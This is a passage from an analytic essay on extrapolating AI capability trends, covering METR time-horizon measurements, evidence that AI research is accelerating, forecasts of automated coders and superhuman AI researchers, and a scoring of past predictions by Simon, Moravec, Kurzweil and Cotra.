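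The two-part model has held up somewhat better. When reasoning is halfway to its maximum and base abilities have almost levelled off, the horizon can roughly double again at most. METR's seven-month trend gives about six hours for June 2026, so the model's ceiling is around 12 hours, or 19 on the January tasks. The 27 hours measured in November is above that too, but the gap is small enough that the change of tasks could explain it.

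Even if progress follows an S-curve, the bend would be hard to recognize in time. An S-curve falls below the exponential it started on by exactly the share of its ceiling that it has reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling it is 5 percent below, and at the inflection point it is 50 percent below, or one doubling. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned more than three doublings, so METR could measure a model at the inflection point and be unable to tell. A few successive models would have to fall short of the exponential before anyone could be confident that the curve was bending.

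Ge and colleagues offered their curves to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. They said, correctly, that the data alone could not decide between the alternatives. Their simple S-curve failed a few months later, which is a good example of how little a close fit proves.

### How long a mysterious trend lasts

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers people who keep saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-curves). He agrees that they do, but says a trend need not bend at the moment someone happens to be analysing it.

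Alexander gives two earlier examples of people who expected a bend too soon. Birth rates have fallen steadily in many countries, but the United Nations has kept predicting that the decline was about to slow. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted each year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. He ranks Ge and colleagues first among those who have made this mistake.

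These are good examples of a mistake, but he picked them because the forecasters were wrong in the same direction. His account of the airspeed record is a counterexample. Engineers improved propeller planes until the planes reached their limit, then switched to turbojets, and so on through three or four kinds of engine. The record rose to about 3,500 kilometres an hour and stopped because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind. Someone who extended the trend at the wrong moment would have expected much faster planes than anyone built.

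Airspeed also fits the two-part model fairly well, since one S-curve followed another until no new ones came. Alexander therefore disagrees with Ge and colleagues less than it seems. They agree that AI will keep its pace only if researchers keep finding new methods, but disagree about what to assume when nobody knows whether that will happen.

Alexander advises studying the process behind the trend if possible. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how soon people recover and how many are still susceptible can predict when an epidemic will peak. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

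The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted *a* years so far. It will last at least *r* more only if those *a* years turn out to be no more than a fraction a/(a + r) of its whole life, and for an observer who arrives at random the chance of this is

a / (a + r)

When r equals a, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the past life. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019. After seven years, the chance that the trend lasts another two is 7/9, or 78 percent.

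Whether the curve continues, bends or steepens depends heavily on when the trend began. Progress on several measures has been faster since OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, but training compute has grown quickly since about 2010.

| The trend began in | Years so far | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, with fast growth in training compute | 16 | 11% | 24% |
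| 2019, with METR's oldest models | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, with reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 71% |

All three starting dates are defensible, so the rule can't give a single probability that "the trend" will end. The rows conflict less if they describe different trends. The fast pace since 2024 could have a 50 percent chance of ending within two years, while the slower growth since 2019 has only a 22 percent chance.

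Alexander's rule predicts when a trend will change shape, so a trend can "end" by getting steeper as well as by flattening. The trend dated from 2019 arguably steepened in 2024. Some of the 22 percent therefore represents faster progress.

Lindy's law is also suitable only when we have no better information about how long something will last. It would give a man of 80 an even chance of reaching 160, and we reject that because we know how long people live. Forecasters know less about AI than doctors know about ageing, but they know that chip production and money can't keep up with the present growth of training compute for many more years. They should use that knowledge first and apply Lindy's law only to what they don't know, such as whether researchers will invent another method as useful as reasoning.

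### Evidence that progress has sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration. It backtested eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and repeated the test, adding one more AI model to the fitted data each time.

On three of the measures, including time horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training them for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

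Predicting scores left out of the fit is a good but incomplete answer to the complaint about straight lines found afterwards, because nobody would have thought to give reasoning models their own line before those models had done well. Several upward-bending curves also predicted the scores nearly as well as the pair of lines. The difference matters a great deal for long forecasts, because a pair of lines means that progress sped up once, while an upward bend means that it is still speeding up.

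More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that progress had sped up again at Anthropic, based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Reasoning models arrived during that earlier period, so the doubling comes on top of most of the speed-up that Epoch AI found.

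METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published part of its case rests on the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index, which has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this estimate is lower either because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would mean some of the acceleration never happened, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

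Models available to the public give weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration unsurprising and alarming. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but unreleased models rule out that reading.

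A single jump could have several causes. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caught up with its competitors, or might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger. METR has since examined the company's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

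Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw everything might reach a different conclusion.

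The public therefore has to treat the estimate partly as expert testimony. METR took no payment for the work, and Mowshowitz points out that its team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes the result a little more believable than if they had been hoping for it. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated, which makes the latest part of the curve the hardest to measure. Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but nobody knows well by how much.

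### Feedback and diminishing returns

If AI is speeding up AI research, the curve could keep getting steeper, because better AI would produce better researchers, who would produce better AI. Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's assessment, considers how large the effect on researchers must already be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

If training compute grows no faster than before and the pace of overall progress still doubles, all of the extra progress must come from better algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Epoch AI's growth rates imply about 3.5 times as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the pace turns 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute into 225-fold, and algorithms would have to supply a factor of 45 instead of 3.

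Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling research output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine. She raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold. The two agree well, but the agreement depends on a chain of rough assumptions, and Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

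In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against runaway growth. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the slow fish in the shallows first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent more and more on research as its productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because discoveries get harder to make no matter who is doing the research.

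He is surely right that ideas get harder to find. Whether that stops the acceleration depends on how much harder they get compared with how much faster researchers become. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes AI researchers work twice as fast.

| Work needed for each new doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Result |
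|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 7, 5 | Growth gets steeper |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Growth stays exponential |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 41 | Growth slows down |

Returns diminish in every row, but growth still accelerates in the top one. In Thorstad's example of chips, research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years. At one doubling every two years, that period contains about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If AI follows the same pattern, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of ability made research more than 14 percent faster. Nobody knows whether AI follows this pattern, and drug research became harder much more quickly than chip research, relative to what each produced.

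Thorstad's other main argument is about bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow tenth might be waiting for a large training run to finish, or deciding which problem to work on. METR recently asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

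A twofold speed-up is well within the limit that such a bottleneck would set. Tom Davidson, who models how AI might speed up its own development, thinks the doubling refutes economists who expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold research back almost at once, but not those who expect the shortage to matter later, which he had always found more plausible (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

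In the top row of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 48 months. No real quantity can do that, so the assumptions must fail at some point. Thorstad recalls a famous model from 1960 in which the world's population grew hyperbolically, as it had for much of history, and became infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Its growth did accelerate for a long time, but then people began to have fewer children.

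Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will improve itself until it exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he says that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Advanced AI has to match human experts, a much nearer goal that AI could reach even if the curve never steepens.

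## From a rising measurement to advanced AI

Matching human experts is a nearer goal than superintelligence, but a forecaster who extends METR's line still has to assume that an AI with a time horizon of some particular length can do nearly all intellectual work as well as experts. The curve can't support this assumption, because no AI has yet reached that level and had its time horizon measured.

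### Why ten times longer isn't ten times better

The simplest way to get from a rising measurement to advanced AI is to treat the time horizon as an amount of capability. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) do this in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. From METR's original doubling time of seven months, they conclude that AI systems become over three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. They project that AI in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5.

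By those two figures, GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But O'Neill and colleagues also cite a test of ten areas of mental ability, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. On that test, GPT-5 is only about twice as capable.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that would settle such a question. A point on a test can stand for a large or a small gain in ability, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. The time horizon does have a consistent unit, since two hours is twice one hour, but doubling the time horizon may not mean doubling ability.

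METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis finds that absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an hour might take an educated layperson weeks with the textbooks, but few people would call the student hundreds of times as intelligent.

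If Lewis is right, equal steps in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors, so a steadily doubling horizon means steady rather than exponential improvement. Lewis calculates that each doubling corresponds to a score about six percentage points higher on METR's set of tasks. A tenfold longer horizon is 3.3 doublings, or about 20 points, so "ten times as capable" and "20 points better on a test" can describe the same progress. Lewis does not insist on the second description, since employers pay for labour by the hour and an AI that can do tasks twice as long might well be worth twice as much.

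The choice of unit also affects claims that progress has sped up. METR's chart joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate strong AIs from weak ones more sharply. If so, a series of AIs improving at a constant pace would seem to accelerate when it moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Benchmarks published since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, so the Epoch Capabilities Index could show the same false acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it concerns the 2024 speed-up, not the later one that METR found at Anthropic.

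A forecaster only needs to know which tasks matter to predict that an AI will finish a given task by a given date, and can do so without a unit for measuring ability.

### Picking the finishing line

Forecasters mostly pick a task length by judgement, and a work month is a popular choice. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has used much longer lengths. Lewis puts these at roughly 3 to 125 years at an 80 percent success rate.

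A threshold of 125 years is 1,500 times as long as one of one month, a difference of 10.6 doublings. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, these take a little over three years, and at seven months per doubling they take about six. So a 1,500-fold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only three to six years. As with Cotra's biological anchors, fast growth reduces how much a badly chosen threshold shifts the forecast.

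That is true only if being able to do tasks of some length is enough to make an AI advanced. An AI might complete year-long programming projects from a written specification and still be unable to judge which projects are worth starting. In that case, no horizon on METR's kind of task would amount to advanced AI. The required length could also be set too high, because managers already divide long projects into week-long pieces, and an AI that could do every piece might not need a long horizon.

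*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his threshold for automating programming from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of just over an hour, more than 1,000 times shorter than either threshold. No measurement could have shown which threshold was right, so the revision rests on his impression of the model.

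### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo's threshold is an input to the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress might unfold once AI does more of the research. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The last relevant milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is very close to advanced AI.

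These definitions are better than a task length because they describe what a company would do rather than a test result. But the model still needs a measured quantity to forecast when they will be met. It originally used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how much the trend should steepen as effective compute grows, so their predictions differ enormously. In August the three forecasters therefore added two other anchors, coding speed-up and revenue.

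The speed-up anchor, their favourite, uses the factor *u* by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI is no help, *u* is 1, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T)

Here u₀ is the present speed-up and T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The excess over 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

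A speed-up of 20 is easier to defend as a threshold than a horizon of one or three years, but the current speed-up is hard to know. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey from April, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. The table keeps Kokotajlo's doubling time and threshold and changes only the starting value.

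| Present speed-up | Source of the figure | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR study, low end | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR study, high end | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | Autumn 2027 |

The range still spans two and a half years, but most of the uncertainty is now about a quantity that exists and that better studies could measure.

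Revenue is easier to measure than either of the other two. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold each year, to roughly 10 billion dollars. Three more years at that rate would bring it to 10 trillion dollars, about a third of current US output, so growth must soon either slow or come from AI doing a large part of the economy's work. But a company can also earn more by winning customers from its competitors, and growth of that kind is weak evidence of what its AI can do.

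The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if three separate teams had chosen the inputs.

The group's forecasts moved a good deal during 2026. They assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
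| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027, according to every author |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

The April and August dates are medians with wide ranges around them. In August, Eli Lifland gave an 80 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

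In November the authors moved to a later milestone while also moving to an earlier date. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November.

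They dealt with this by keeping only the simulated futures that agreed with METR's estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and reality happens to match one of its unlikely outcomes, but those outcomes are a poor guide to dates if the model is wrong, and the authors are still trying to find out where it went wrong. At the low end of METR's range for the acceleration, AI's contribution would also be only about 1.2.

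Lifland and colleagues checked the result with simpler extrapolations. One extends the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gives a date before the end of 2027. Another extends the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated, and gives late 2027. A third extends the trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but the methods rely heavily on information from one company.

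### One record, several dates

Others who looked at the same evidence that autumn named different years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. Cotra pointed out in November that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

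A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was much more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November.

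| Who, in 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 6 November | Superintelligence, by naive extrapolation | Within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, 27 November | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | 20 percent before 2029 |
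| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The forecasts differ partly because their milestones differ, since full automation probably includes physical work. But Lifland's group gives AI that beats experts a higher chance of arriving before 2028 than Erdil gives it of arriving explosively before 2029.

They must disagree about more than which time horizon is long enough. Even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass 80,000 work years before 2040, and nobody proposes a threshold that high. A median of 2040 makes sense only if the trend slows, or if full automation needs something that METR's kind of task doesn't test at any length.

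### Where test scores and office work part ways

METR itself lists several ways its original tasks were easier than real work, and Witkin reviews them in *Against the METR graph*. A program could score every task, which ruled out most questions of judgement. The AI didn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely had to conserve resources, a single mistake seldom ruined the attempt, and its surroundings didn't change while it worked. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half.

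Those models are now almost two years old, so the 30 percent is out of date. Witkin goes too far in concluding that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. One reader replied that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict in advance where the trend will fail to carry over. In 2025, METR tested whether the trend carries over by applying its method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. If software and computer use both improve at the rate METR currently measures, computer use is about a year and a half to two years behind.

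METR's November tests included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

Epoch AI's trial on its own office work also shows that an index score can be a poor guide to how well a model does such work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index, but against the standard for employees, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output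 to better human work, and an AI gains little from redrafting if it can't tell which draft is better.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

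OpenAI published more detailed figures in a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents finished 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) had reported in September that people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

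The same AI can complete some tasks that last several days and fail at half of those that last an afternoon, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. A company can therefore announce that its AI "can" do tasks lasting several days as soon as it completes some of them.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate AI's horizon at each company, meaning the length of task it can complete there with 80 percent success. Naam also estimated the same models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes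 at Google.

A constant gap would only push back the forecast dates. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If that continued, agents' performance at work would fall further behind their performance on tests. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI says its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Harder tasks of the same length would hold the internal horizon down even while the agents improved.

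One of the critics' three replies to Naam is that the Epoch index might not be the right measure. This is a fair worry about the size of the gap, since converting an index score into an 80 percent horizon adds a lot of error. But METR directly measured an 80 percent horizon of just over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, already five times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare those two companies with the best models from any developer, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, for which Naam compared like with like. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

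The third reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the researcher's idea doesn't work. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI could not complete more than 80 percent at any length. If 15 percent were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, that share of impossible tasks would cut the 80 percent horizon to a tenth but shorten the 50 percent horizon by less than half.

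OpenAI's figures don't seem to fit that pattern. Success on 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks suggests a 50 percent horizon of about two hours, roughly ten times the 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has about the same ratio on METR's tasks, which are all supposed to be possible. This is a rough check on a few published numbers, but it suggests that impossible tasks are not the main explanation.

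Differences between the people whose times define task length may explain more of the gap. Witkin notes that METR once gave the same jobs on its own code to its usual testers and to the engineers who maintain that code, and the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the times of researchers who know their own projects, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take METR's testers 10 to 36 hours. Correcting for that would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

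The AI would then be doing much better than Naam's headline suggests, but the correction doesn't fix the forecasts. A forecast of when AI can replace OpenAI's researchers needs a threshold measured in those researchers' hours. Converted to METR's hours, that threshold is 5 to 18 times longer, which postpones the date by 8 to 15 months at the current rate.

### Open problems and checkable answers

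The best evidence that the rising curves lead to expert work comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

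djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI merely searches for counterexamples faster than people can. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI sometimes supplied the ideas, too. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and clarified them.

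These results also show that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so we can't say how many working hours the task takes. AI helped to prove it in the same month that METR put the best public models' time horizon at 27 hours.

Mathematics stands out because a computer can check every step of a proof, which makes the field well suited to reinforcement learning. During a long run, the checker also catches an error before the AI builds a week's work on it.

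Checking also makes a low success rate useful. If an AI has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct proof after 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, somebody has to read hundreds of convincing wrong proofs. In October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. This was a historic success in mathematics, but the same success rate would be far too low for a lawyer.

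Another advantage of famous conjectures is that people chose the questions long ago and agreed on what would count as an answer. Much intellectual work consists of deciding what to ask. AI research lies in between, because a researcher can measure whether a new training method works, but only after paying for the experiment, and can't use a score to tell in advance which experiment is worth the money.

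Patel's date of 2030 therefore depends on whether AI's success in mathematics will extend to work without quick, reliable checks. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review calls this the central question about METR's November results. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models might acquire good judgement as a side effect of training on proofs and programs, or developers might find a way to train it directly. METR's test is one way to find out, since its staff would notice if an AI designed an evaluation they wanted to use.

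## How past extrapolations of AI progress have fared

Since the 1950s, researchers have been predicting when machines will reach human-level intelligence. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check which kinds of forecast were accurate.

### Two predictions about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and prove an important new theorem. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

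IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. Both events took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted. In 1985, there were still many jobs that no machine could do, such as driving a taxi.

Herbert Simon based his failed predictions about AI on a theory. He and Allen Newell had written a few programs, one of which could prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and they were confident in their theory that thinking is a search through possibilities. They had no series of data to extrapolate. Their record is therefore a reason to distrust experts who believe they have discovered how intelligence works, although people often cite it as a warning against extrapolating AI progress.

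In the late 1980s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil noted that the best chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players hardly improved. By extending these trends, he predicted that programs would overtake the best players in 1998, one year later than Deep Blue's actual victory. Chess ratings helped because they put people and programs on the same scale, so Kurzweil could see what rating programs had to reach. No such scale exists for intellectual work in general.

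### Moravec and Kurzweil on hardware

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion calculations a second, a lower figure than his 1998 estimate. He wrote that if the trend in computing prices held, a 10-million-dollar supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a 1,000-dollar personal computer would reach it by 2030. If anything, both dates were too late, since Virginia Tech built a machine of about that speed for some 5 million dollars in 2003, and a 700-dollar graphics card could match it by 2017.

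Moravec was much less accurate about when the machines would be able to do particular tasks. In a 1999 magazine article, he expected robots with roughly a lizard's intelligence to dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010. In 2010, people could buy a robot that vacuumed, but not one that did all those chores.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain makes 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's later figure, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it by 2019. A $1,000 graphics card of 2019 made about 13 trillion ordinary calculations a second, so his prediction was too high by a factor of about 1,500. It was still too high by a factor of nearly 200 for the less precise arithmetic that AI programs mostly use.

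Yet Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is now within the range of forecasts by people who follow the field closely. He may be right about the date despite having been badly wrong about a step on the way to it. Moravec's predictions were right about hardware but wrong about robots. The price of computing was predictable over decades, but neither of them had measurements linking it to what a machine could do. Cotra's biological anchors have a similar gap.

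### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

METR's time horizon measures ability directly, so forecasts of it should be easier to score. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon METR found on software tasks by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent growth seemed faster. She gave a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

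Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | just under 20 hours |
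| Cotra in January | 24 hours |
| A doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 hours |
| Cotra in March | over 100 hours |

In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, so Cotra's January forecast looks good after all, and her later correction to 100 hours looks like an overreaction. The correction assumed three doublings in ten months, which was a plausible pace. Its weak point was the starting estimate of 12 hours, since METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 reached down to 5.3 hours. The same growth from 5.3 hours leads to 44 hours.

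This conclusion is tentative because the November tasks were new and harder. But even the largest error that ErnestScribbler considered would put the true figure at only 62 hours. Cotra had also warned in March that her colleagues might struggle to build tasks long enough to test her prediction. A forecast can become impossible to score if AI improves beyond what the test can measure.

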